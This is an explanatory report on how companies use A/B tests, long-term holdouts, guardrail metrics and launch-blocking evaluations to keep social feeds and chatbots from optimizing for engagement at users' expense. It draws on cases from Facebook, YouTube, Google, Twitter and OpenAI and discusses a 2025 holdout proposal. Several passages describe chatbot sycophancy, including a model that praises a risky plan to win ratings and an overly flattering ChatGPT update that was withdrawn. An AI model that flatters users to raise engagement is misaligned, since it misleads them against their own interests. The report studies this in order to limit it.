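# Long-term holdouts, guardrail metrics and launch-blocking behavior tests as limits on engagement optimization

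## How engagement decides which version ships, and three ways to limit it

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behavior. Companies that run social media feeds and AI chatbots use these tests to decide which version everyone will get. They judge the versions partly by engagement, which is what users do with the product (clicks, likes, messages, ratings, time spent), and partly by retention, which is whether users come back. They often measure retention as the share of users active each day, week or month.

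A better product tends to raise both figures, but flattery, dependence and compulsive use can raise them too. Companies have three checks against gains from these other causes. They can keep a random group of users off new changes for months and compare them with everyone else, set a limit on how far a measure such as well-being or trust may fall, or refuse to release a version that fails a test of its behavior. How much each check can do depends on where companies apply it in the release process.

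### From candidate to release

A candidate change to a feed might be a new formula for ordering posts. For a chatbot, it might be a newly trained model or a rewritten system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Engineers first run offline evaluations, which test the candidate on prepared prompts or simulated conversations without live users. If the results look good, they give the candidate to a small random share of users for a week or two and keep a comparison group on the current version. Because users are assigned at random, a large enough difference in behavior between the groups was probably caused by the change. If the candidate does better, the company raises its share of traffic until everyone has it.

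OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new versions of ChatGPT before release, as of May 2025. Staff tested a candidate version offline on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced model designers talked with it at length, and safety evaluations covered dangerous uses. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

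Meta's process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger relied more openly on engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) typically gave a new model and the current one 10% of traffic each and measured the results after seven days. They judged success mainly by "breadth", the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight models they deployed after the public launch in July 2024 beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

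These tests are short because companies run so many of them and want answers quickly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers practical knowledge from 26 experts at 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The experts agreed that the business outcomes their companies care about most take too long to observe in an ordinary test, so teams measure a short-run effect and extrapolate. Typically, a team has seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits, and wants to know how a ranking change will affect daily active users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that a similar problem may exist for chatbots when a team changes the model or system prompt.

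Engineers call the outcome a company ultimately wants its north star. A proxy is a quicker measure that stands in for it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives user retention as an example of a north star and engagement as an example of a proxy. Engagement responds more readily than retention to product changes, so a short test is more likely to detect the effect.

### Four levels of objective

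The claim that a platform "maximizes engagement" can therefore mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a company can pursue a metric.

| Level | What it guides | Time span | Typical measures on a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Targets for a team or the whole company | No fixed period | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see rule-breaking posts |
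| Holdback goal | Team targets, judged against users who did not receive the new features | 6 to 12 months | Differences in daily active users, views and content quality |
| Launch metric | Whether to release one feature | 1 to 2 weeks | Differences in clicks, views and content quality |
| Ranking weights | Which posts a user sees | Each time the feed ranks posts | Estimated probability of a click, estimated quality |

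At the lowest level, software estimates how likely a particular user is to click on, like or share a particular post, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top. A high weight on clicks is enough to give a sensational headline prominence, even if nobody at the company decided that it deserved it.

A chatbot's counterpart to a feed's ranking weights is the training reward, a score for each trial reply. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many such scores, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. Nie and colleagues came especially close to what feeds do by training models to estimate the probability that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and the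 probability of a thumbs-up. They used both estimates to choose replies for further training, although preferences from trained annotators supplied the main reward. The parallel is imperfect because a ranking weight only changes which existing posts appear, while a reward changes how the model writes.

### How a flattering answer wins

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job to sell a product that nobody has bought yet. Version A asks how long his savings would last and suggests finding ten paying customers first. Version B praises his courage and tells him that doubters never build anything. He gives version B a thumbs-up and comes back the next evening to talk about the logo. In a seven-day A/B test, version B has a better rating, more messages and higher retention, but the test doesn't measure what happens to his savings over the following year.

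Version B shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy is one form of user-influencing behavior, which is output that raises a metric by changing the user's beliefs, feelings or habits instead of serving the user better.

Experimental evidence supports the first half of this story, in which the user prefers version B. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic system won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave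 the most useful advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude also gave favorable ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. That evidence is weaker, because each rating applied to an entire conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

People's preference for flattery also varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the widest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so people may well choose the honest answer in a given comparison.

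Companies compare versions repeatedly, so small effects can add up. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and each release raises that figure by 3% of its current level, the first release brings it to 5.15%, a change no tester would notice. After twenty releases it is about 9%. Each A/B test compared a candidate only with its immediate predecessor, so none measured the total increase. Engagement drift is the gradual change that comes from repeatedly choosing versions for higher engagement or retention.

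Repeated selection can accumulate real gains even when the individual tests are inconclusive. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, rewrote the system prompt of Ash, a mental health chatbot, through eight rounds of A/B tests lasting about 48 hours each, and chose the winners by next-day retention. Seven rounds produced a winner, but only two of those winners were statistically convincing alone. Multiplied together, the measured gains came to 29.4%, which is too high because the version with the best result in a noisy test has usually had some luck. After correcting for this, they put the total at 13.2%. The share of sycophantic messages did not grow, staying between roughly 1.6% and 2.7%, under a rule that excluded any version that did worse on that measure.

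The results for Meta's characters are harder to interpret. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one, since preachy replies became rarer over the same period. But a drift toward flattery would also raise positive sentiment, and we can't tell from engagement figures which of the two happened.

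### Where the three checks act

A long-term holdout, also called a holdback, is a random group of users kept off one or more changes for months or years, for comparison with everyone else. In *KuaFu* (2026), engineers at an online shopping service moved a new recommendation feature from 1% to 100% of traffic over four weeks, then kept 5% of visitors on the old version for ten more months. Sales value was 1.37% higher with the new feature. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) explains that Netflix periodically runs a "cumulative holdback" on a small fraction of its members to measure the joint effect of many changes to its personalization. This design is well suited to detecting drift because it compares the current product with a much older one. It is poor at showing which change caused a difference, because it measures the effect of all the changes together.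 Both holdouts were run to measure progress, and a company looking for harm would have to record other things, such as survey answers about well-being.

Holdouts also deny some people what the company believes is the better product. Zhu and colleagues kept no users on Ash's original prompt because their policy forbids leaving people on a prompt they strongly believe is worse.

A guardrail metric is a launch metric that a change is not meant to improve but may not worsen beyond a set limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's version. Let δ be the true effect of a change on the guardrail metric and ε the largest loss that the team will accept. The null hypothesis is that δ ≤ −ε, a loss of at least ε, and the change passes only if the test rejects it. A change must pass on every guardrail metric but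 needs a significant improvement on only one success metric. Further tests check all these metrics for declines and the experiment itself for faults.

How well a guardrail limits harm depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a team will accept a fall of at most 1% in a trust score. An estimated change of −0.3%, with a plausible range from −0.8% to +0.2%, passes. The same estimate with a range from −1.5% to +0.9% fails, because a loss larger than 1% remains possible. A laxer team might let a change through unless the score shows a statistically significant fall. Both results would then pass, and a noisier score would leave more harm undetected. The choice of metric matters at least as much. In Spotify's own example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, which protects one kind of engagement from another but doesn't limit engagement itself.

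A launch-blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops a release even when other metrics look good. It measures the behavior that the training reward or system prompt has produced, and can be run before any user tries the new version. OpenAI's blocking evaluations in early 2025 dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. After withdrawing an overly flattering ChatGPT update that April, the company committed to treating personality and other behavior problems as grounds to block a launch.

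None of the three checks changes the company goal at the top of the table. A firm that wants more daily users will keep producing candidates that increase their number, and the checks can only remove some of those candidates.

### What a check has to get right

Three questions apply to each of these checks. Does it measure something that the behavior makes worse? Is it sensitive enough to detect the damage, and does it do so in time? Does a bad result stop the change?

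Running a longer experiment is not enough to satisfy the first of these. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Short tests are therefore often a decent guide to a company's own long-run metrics. But if flattery brings people back for years, it will look like a success in a holdout that records only retention, however long the holdout runs. The check needs to include a measure that flattery damages, such as the accuracy of the chatbot's answers or the state of the user's life outside the chat.

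*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more readily a proxy responds in the short term, the worse it tends to be at detecting movements in the long-term goal. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses 554 past A/B tests to score proxies on both qualities, favoring those that move often and in the same direction as the long-term outcome. Thumbs-up ratings respond within days, but Cunningham and colleagues note that well-being surveys respond so weakly that only very large samples reveal a change. Retention is also slow to respond. Experts in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* said that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test records little more than a quarter of it.

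Timing is a particular problem for chatbots because they change so fast. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. A twelve-month holdout started at the beginning of that period would have produced results on the first update only after the fifth had shipped.

Companies differ widely on whether a bad result stops a change. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose and test changes to a commercial recommender. A change that breaches a guardrail goes to human review, and it can still ship if the gain is large enough to justify a moderate deterioration. Ash's rule had no such exception. In the fourth round of tests, a prompt that asked for shorter replies had acceptable retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, against 2.72% for the version then in use. Zhu and colleagues excluded the prompt and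 promoted another candidate, though some users had already spent two days talking to the excluded version.

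## Holdouts at Facebook, YouTube and Google that reversed short-term results

A change to a feed can raise engagement for a month but lower it after two years, and other changes can reduce engagement at first but later more than make up the loss. Staff at Facebook, YouTube and Google found both kinds of effect by following comparison groups for longer than an ordinary A/B test lasts. In several of these cases, a two-week test would have pointed to the wrong decision. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, books and blog posts, so the direction of the results is better documented than the design of the tests or the size of the groups.

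### Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms

Facebook's ranking formula includes estimates of what each user will click on or share, as well as quality terms that raise or lower a post's score no matter who sees it. Some of these terms lower the scores of clickbait and links to ad farms, which are websites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

Facebook measured the effect of the terms by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of them. It called this group the minimal integrity holdout, using "integrity" to mean work against spam, misinformation and abuse. Cunningham and colleagues report that the group was more active than other users on most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown to users), but less active overall after two years. Turning off the terms for clickbait and ad farms had the biggest impact.

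A plausible explanation is that clickbait works until people learn what it is. A headline that promises a doctor's shocking discovery gets clicks from people who would have scrolled past a plainer one. Those extra clicks come immediately, but the articles disappoint, and over months of repeated disappointment people open Facebook less often.

The one-month figure comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a file titled "Deep Dive On Minimal Integrity Holdout" among the more than 1,300 internal files that the former employee Frances Haugen gave to Congress and the press. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many users were in the group or how large the eventual decline was. The effect must have changed sign between the first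 month and the twenty-fourth, but two readings are not enough to determine when.

The reversal may also have happened partly because Facebook's engineers keep changing the ranking formula. If they added new quality terms during those two years and withheld them from the group as well, the two feeds grew further apart, and part of the decline reflects a worse feed rather than users slowly losing patience with the same one. Both explanations favor keeping the quality terms, but they imply different test lengths. A company has to wait for damage from lost patience to appear, while a short test of the later version might have quickly found damage from a worse feed.

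Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a different program with a similar name. To measure what enforcement achieves, the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement. The minimal integrity holdout selected users instead of posts, so it could show how the same people's activity changed over time.

Facebook's result fits what other companies believe about their own feeds. Specialists from seven large platforms, at the workshop behind the report by Cunningham and colleagues, generally thought that many kinds of quality measure increase long-term retention, and most platforms give such measures substantial weight even though this somewhat reduces short-term engagement.

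### YouTube's tabloid videos and Facebook's notifications

At YouTube, engineers demoted videos the company had labeled tabloid-style or "trashy". Three weeks later, total watch time had fallen by 0.5%. By three months it had recovered and risen above the level of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from a book on setting company goals by the investor John Doerr, who quotes Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive. They don't report the size of the holdout group or of the final gain.

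A team that judged the change by watch time after two or three weeks would have rejected it. YouTube kept penalizing such videos, and in 2021 Goodrow still described predicted labels for sensational tabloid content as part of its ranking. The company had reported a similar sequence after 2012, when it began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term.

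The short-term result of Facebook's notification experiment took longer to reverse. Notifications bring people back to the app, so sending fewer immediately reduces visits. Five of the company's data scientists suspected that the drop was temporary, because people who were happier with Facebook would eventually use it more. They kept one group on a small number of notifications for a year. Visits fell at first and then slowly recovered, and by the end of the year the group was using Facebook more than people who received the usual number. The data scientists attributed this to people opening the app more often on their own when they were interrupted less.

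The data scientists' account appeared on Meta's analytics blog as "Notifications: why less is more". *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a post on an independent blog, quotes the account's main findings and reproduces a chart of the recovery, but gives no group size or percentages. Based on the experiment, the data scientists recommend both sending only a few notifications and choosing the most relevant ones, such as those a user would probably rate five out of five in a survey. Better selection may therefore have contributed as much to the gain as sending fewer notifications.

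Later work at Instagram also reduced notifications, but with less evidence about long-term effects. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates how much a notification will change a user's behavior and sends those with the largest estimated effect. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications this way than when it chose the ones people were most likely to click, and engagement did not decline. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that penalizing repetitive notifications significantly reduced the daily volume, while the share that people clicked went up.

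A higher click-through rate is weaker evidence than a year of data on visits, because the rate can rise without anyone clicking more. If someone clicks on two of ten daily notifications and Instagram drops five they would have ignored, their click-through rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but they still click twice a day.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Google had the most precise method for separating a change's immediate effect from its effect on people's habits. Search users who click on several useless ads learn to ignore ads. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness" and call a growing willingness to click "ads sightedness." Both affect revenue because Google earns money when people click on ads.

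An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning, even if it runs for months. If one group sees more ads than the other for three months, by the third month its members have more ads to click on but have also begun to ignore ads, and the test measures only the combined effect on clicks. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect is often much larger than the learning, and that it also varies with the season and with other changes to the product. They found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

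The researchers solved the problem by running the experiment in three stages. First, both groups receive the same version, to confirm that they behave alike. Then one group receives the new version for a period of months. In the last stage, called the post-period, both groups return to the same version while the researchers keep measuring. Because both groups now see the same kind of results page, the page can't explain a difference in how often they click. If people who spent three months with extra ads now click 2% less than the others, the difference comes from what they learned during those months.

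The post-period comes at the end, so the researchers would learn nothing about habits for months. They added a second comparison that works while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google also gave the new version to a fresh random sample of people who had almost always seen the old one. That day, the fresh sample and the long-term group saw the same version but had different histories, so the difference in their behavior showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

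Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, put the logic into a short calculation. Take two time periods. One group uses the new version in both, and another switches to it only in the second. Let α be the normal level of clicking, β the effect of the second period itself (a holiday, for example), τ the immediate effect of the new version, and δ the effect of having already used it for a period. In the second period, the averages are:

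- long-term group: α + β + τ + δ
- newly switched group: α + β + τ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves δ, the learning. The season and the immediate effect cancel out because they are the same in both groups.

Hohnhold and colleagues used this method to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with a single learning rate fit all ten reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on determined whether they became more or less willing to click. They measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page behind it was.

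Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and the business. They also used the results to build a formula that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that most teams don't have to wait for long-term results.

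That formula rests on few observations because each one required a separate study in which people typically used the changed version for about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that a model with so little data can easily fit chance patterns. They also found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict than the effects of ad changes. A similar formula for another product would need its own long experiments.

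### How an effect crosses zero

A made-up example shows how the timing of a reversal can mislead a company. Suppose that a change immediately raises activity by 0.4%, and that annoyance gradually takes away up to a full percentage point. With *t* in months, the effect in percent is:

effect(t) = 0.4 − 1.0 × (1 − e^(−t/12))

The numbers resemble Facebook's one-month result but are not an estimate of it.

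| Time since the change | Immediate effect | Learned effect | Total effect at that time | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +0.40% | −0.04% | +0.36% | +0.38% |
| 3 months | +0.40% | −0.22% | +0.18% | +0.28% |
| 6 months | +0.40% | −0.39% | +0.01% | +0.19% |
| 12 months | +0.40% | −0.63% | −0.23% | +0.03% |
| 24 months | +0.40% | −0.86% | −0.46% | −0.17% |

At two weeks the change looks like a success. Its effect crosses zero shortly after the sixth month, so a company that checked then would conclude that the change had made no difference. The effect keeps falling toward −0.6%.

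The last column matters because companies often report the average over a whole experiment. In this example, that average stays positive for more than thirteen months. A team that reported only the average after a year would record a tiny gain, even though users in the twelfth month were already less active than the comparison group. Results from a long holdout should therefore include a separate figure for the most recent weeks.

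Google's method would reveal the problem much earlier, before the gain disappeared. After three months the total would still be +0.18%, but a post-period would show that changes in people's habits had already reduced their activity by 0.22%.

It would not necessarily know where the erosion would stop. A different change could have the same immediate gain but lose at most 0.3 percentage points to annoyance, and lose them more quickly (with 3.6 in place of 12 in the formula). After one month the original change would stand at +0.32% and this one at +0.33%, a difference too small to detect in most tests. The original would eventually fall to −0.6%, while the other would settle at +0.1%. Google could make better predictions because its ten changes had shared a learning rate, which its researchers could use to estimate how much of the learning was still to come. A company without such a record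 has to wait longer to see where a change will settle.

Detecting small effects also requires many users. If monthly activity varies across users with a standard deviation as large as its average, a holdout would need about 370,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.46% decline at month 24, even with a much larger comparison group. Facebook and YouTube can hold out that many users, but a small chatbot company may not have that many in total.

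### Reading the trend before the test ends

Some reversals become visible within days. In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com home page with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7% and clicks on the button by 28%, but the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people expected the button to open their email as before, clicked again when it didn't, and stopped once they understood the change. Microsoft ended the test early to spare users the frustration.

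Analysts can look for such trends in any experiment, but the obvious comparison, between people on their first day with the new version and people on their fifth, is misleading. Only frequent visitors reach a fifth day in a short test, so this compares everyone with the most loyal users, who may react differently for reasons unrelated to learning.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs only the two original groups. It subtracts the difference between the groups early in the test from the difference later on. In the table above, the total effect falls from +0.36% at two weeks to +0.18% at three months, so the estimated effect of learning in between is −0.18%. This method takes far fewer resources than Google's design, which is important at a company that runs more than 1,000 experiments in a month. If the method detects learning, they usually recommend running the test until the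 effect settles.

The two research groups disagree about how safe this shortcut is. If a change works better in December than in October, the seasonal difference will look like learning after the subtraction. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large distortions of this kind rare, but Hohnhold and colleagues had found that even small shifts in the immediate effect could hide the learning they were trying to measure. Both may be right about their own products. The msn.com effect faded too fast for seasonality to explain, while Google was looking for slow changes in habit, which are easy to confuse with other gradual trends.

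### Lost cookies and users who leave

A long experiment has to keep track of the same people. Google did this with cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser to recognize it later. Someone who clears their cookies looks like a new visitor and may be assigned to the other group. The longer the test runs, the more people it loses. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that when an experiment admits nobody new, the people who keep their cookies become less and less representative of all users.

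Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether such losses might explain their results. They thought this unlikely because ad quality reliably predicted what people appeared to learn, and they saw no reason why it should predict a fault in the cookies. They also ran other checks, including whether larger changes produced larger effects. This is a good answer to the worry about accidental losses, but it is less convincing about people who stop using Google because the ads are bad, since ad quality would predict those departures too.

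A harmful change can look harmless when it causes users to leave. For example, two groups might each have 100 people who click ten times a week. If a change drives away ten people in one group and the remaining 90 click 10.5 times each, clicks per remaining user rise by 5%, but the group's total clicks fall from 1,000 to 945. Analysts can avoid this mistake by counting zero clicks for people who are absent, which Sadeghi and colleagues describe as one option for measures such as clicks and time spent. This works well where people log in, but where the only identifier is a cookie, analysts can't tell a person who has left from one who has cleared their cookies.

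*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) tests a remedy in a simulation. It starts with 14 days of clicks by 41,768 users who had all received the same treatment, then adds an artificial change that users learn about and that causes some to leave. An ordinary analysis of the first week finds a clear increase in clicks, with an average effect of +0.32. The estimated long-term effect is close to zero, which would suggest the change is harmless. A third measure, which also counts the value lost when users leave, shows the change hurts the business overall.

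The simulation shows that the choice of measure can determine the conclusion, but its size and pattern of departures are assumptions. Neither the simulation nor Instagram's 2025 work on notifications provides a new case of a reversal among real users. The experiments at Facebook, YouTube and Google remain the stronger evidence that waiting can change the result.

### Why retention exposed the damage

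Clickbait, trashy videos, constant notifications and irrelevant ads irritate people, who can respond by ignoring them or using the service less. Given enough time, companies can see that response in figures they already collect. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. At first people search more because they haven't found what they wanted, so the engine's share of all searches goes up. Later, more of them abandon it.

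These companies didn't need to measure well-being to discover the problem, and they had a financial reason to fix it. Google showed fewer ads on phones and did better as a business, and YouTube ended up with more watch time. We therefore can't infer from these cases what the companies would have done if the better version for users had permanently lowered engagement. That might happen in feeds whose engagement gains last for years, or with a chatbot that people come to depend on.

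Reversals are probably also less common than these examples suggest. Companies and their executives have more reason to publicize an experiment in which patience with users improved long-term results than one in which it did not. In the Netflix analysis cited by Sigerson and colleagues, waiting two months would have changed the launch decision in only about one test in twenty. But two months would have been too short to catch a reversal like the one in the worked example, so that figure doesn't measure how often slower reversals occur.

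Few reversals are known, so it is hard to decide which tests to prolong. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, companies usually reserve Google's design for a few experiments in which a team already suspects that users will learn. Facebook's data scientists suspected this about notifications and kept their test running through months of lower visits. A team that saw engagement rise after two weeks would have had much less reason to extend its test.

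## The 2025 proposal to require 12-month holdouts

Companies decide for themselves which tests to prolong. In March 2025, a group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, proposed taking that choice away. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), a mix of academics and industry veterans, call on platforms to keep some users on an older version of the product at all times and to publish how those users compare with everyone else.

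Legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. Many attempts at regulation have tried to restrict algorithms or personalization altogether. Moehring and colleagues think that personalized feeds can serve users well and that the problem is the focus on short-term engagement. Long holdouts with public results would give companies a reason to care about long-term effects.

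### What a platform would have to do

Each year, the platform would choose a new holdout group and freeze that group's version of the product as it stood at the start. Everyone else would go on receiving changes. For at least twelve months, the platform would compare the groups on three kinds of measure:

- retention, such as the share of each group still active daily after one, six and twelve months
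- surveys or interviews about good and bad experiences and overall satisfaction
- broader harms or benefits, such as effects on well-being or conflict

The platform would define its own harm measures, preferably using ones that outside researchers have validated. It would publish the combined results for each group, and an independent auditor would examine the experiment every year.

The proposal would let platforms give the holdout group changes meant specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as worsening an eating disorder, as long as those changes don't increase engagement or revenue. Without this exception, a platform would have to withhold protections from people who might urgently need them. But if both groups receive a protection, the comparison can't show whether it works, and the platform gets no credit for it in the published results.

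The holdout group must match the whole user base in age, region and level of use, as far as the platform has the data. It must also be large enough to detect small differences. Moehring and colleagues suggest that if a platform's main measures usually move by a few percentage points in a year, the experiment should be able to detect a change of one point.

Suppose 60% of users are active on a given day. With a much larger comparison group, a platform would need about 19,000 people in the holdout for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in that share. A random group of this size would include only about 190 of the heaviest-using 1% of users, and 19 of the heaviest-using 0.1%. Compulsive use is most likely among these people, but the holdout would include too few of them to study. The proposal therefore calls for oversampling them, which means including more than a random draw would.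 Platforms should do the same for minors and other groups at particular risk.

None of these rules would require a platform to undo a harmful change. Moehring and colleagues rely on publicity. They expect companies to want proof that a year of work left users more satisfied and more likely to stay, which would discourage teams from raising clicks at users' expense. Companies would publish only the combined effect of their changes, so they could keep individual changes secret.

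### Why an auditor must check the old version

Even when a holdout group's product is frozen, its ranking models still need maintenance. Engineers regularly retrain a feed's models on recent behavior. A model last trained in January can't account for the popularity of a singer who becomes famous in June. If the platform stops retraining the holdout's models, the people in that group will see worse and worse recommendations. By December everyone else will seem better off, even if none of the year's changes helped them.

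The platform therefore has to freeze the design of the ranking system while continuing to update its models. A company that neglected the old version in a private experiment would mainly mislead itself, but a company that has to publish the comparison benefits from the neglect because it makes the new version look better. Moehring and colleagues want the auditor to examine both groups' ranking systems, as well as who is in the holdout.

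Even an honest company would have to decide whose behavior to use for retraining. The holdout group may be too small to train a good model. Data from all users would solve that problem, but it would include habits people formed on the new version. An auditor would need enough technical access to judge whether the company's choice had put the holdout at a disadvantage.

### Twitter's chronological feed

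Moehring and colleagues cite two holdouts that ran for years, one at Twitter (now X) and one at Meta. In 2016, Twitter began using machine learning to select and order the posts in its main feed, which had shown the newest first. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts on the ranked feed. Twitter also assigned some new accounts to each group and used differences between the groups to improve its ranking.

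The ranked feed still led to much more use after five years. Bandy and Lazovich (2023) analyzed data from November 2021 in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, and Cunningham and colleagues report from that work that people on the chronological feed had about 38% fewer impressions a day. Staff from several platforms told the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' report that chronological feeds had substantially reduced time spent and retention, and that the effects lasted for months or years.

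These figures measure the whole ranking system, which included quality terms and predicted engagement. The chronological feeds in such experiments usually have some quality filters too. Even so, a company that judged ranking by retention alone would have approved it after one year and probably after five. Ranking does not seem to have driven users away here, as clickbait eventually did on Facebook.

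Bandy and Lazovich used the same holdout to study "marginally abusive" posts, such as insults that don't break Twitter's rules. These made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw on the ranked feed, but people using it saw more of them in total because they saw more posts. Cunningham and colleagues put the rate about 8% higher on the chronological feed. Combined with 38% fewer impressions there, that implies about a third fewer such posts (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). Under the proposal, the platform would choose which measure to publish, and it could pick the share to make its ranking look good.

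Ranking also had political effects that retention could not measure. Huszár and colleagues found that in six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party's politicians more than that of their left-wing counterparts. In Canada, the increase was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a separate experiment in which people answered questions about individual posts. Twitter's ranking showed them more posts that were hostile to their political opponents, and they said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. They also didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

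### Facebook without advertisements

Meta has kept a random 0.5% of Facebook users free of ads in their main feed since 2013. It assigns users when they join and never moves them, so the ad-free group has never seen an ad in that feed. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this holdout to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

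In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. A random selection of those who accepted would later receive a real offer, so people had a reason to answer honestly. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated the price at which half would agree. It was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so judging by time spent alone, the ads would have seemed to make Facebook worse.

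This kind of survey is still too imprecise to detect small losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. An ordinary year of product changes might cause a smaller loss than that, and surveys of general well-being are often less sensitive still.

If ads had driven away the people who hated them most, the survey would have missed those people. The researchers found little sign of this, since the median time on Facebook was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days.

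Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study, and the company controlled the experiment. But academics have since obtained a similar result without Meta's holdout. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. The extension removed 82% of ads for some of them, which increased their time on Facebook by 6% over six weeks but didn't change how much money they wanted for giving up Facebook. Outsiders can remove ads this way, but they can't give people last year's version of Facebook, so a frozen holdout would still depend on the company and its auditor.

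### One result for dozens of changes

In their holdouts, Twitter withheld ranking and Meta withheld ads, so each company knew which feature it was measuring. The proposed holdout would cover everything a platform changed in a year, which could include dozens or hundreds of changes to its recommendations.

A total can be positive even when one of the changes in it is harmful. If 49 changes each raise a satisfaction score by 0.05 points and one lowers it by 1.5, the total is a gain of 0.95 points. Readers can't tell from the published total that removing one change would raise the gain to 2.45.

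Supporters can reply that only the company needs to know which team caused a bad result, and that it can find out by running smaller holdouts for the changes it suspects. This works when the total is bad enough to embarrass the company. When the total is good, as in the example, nobody outside the company has a reason to ask for the breakdown. Separate results for minors and heavy users would expose only the cases where the damage is concentrated in those groups.

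### Users who affect one another

People in a holdout still see what everyone else posts. If Twitter's ranking rewarded anger and politicians responded by writing angrier posts, people on the chronological feed would see those posts too. The difference between the groups would then leave out part of the harm. Huszár and colleagues expected this kind of influence to make the groups more alike, so their figures probably understated the effects of ranking.

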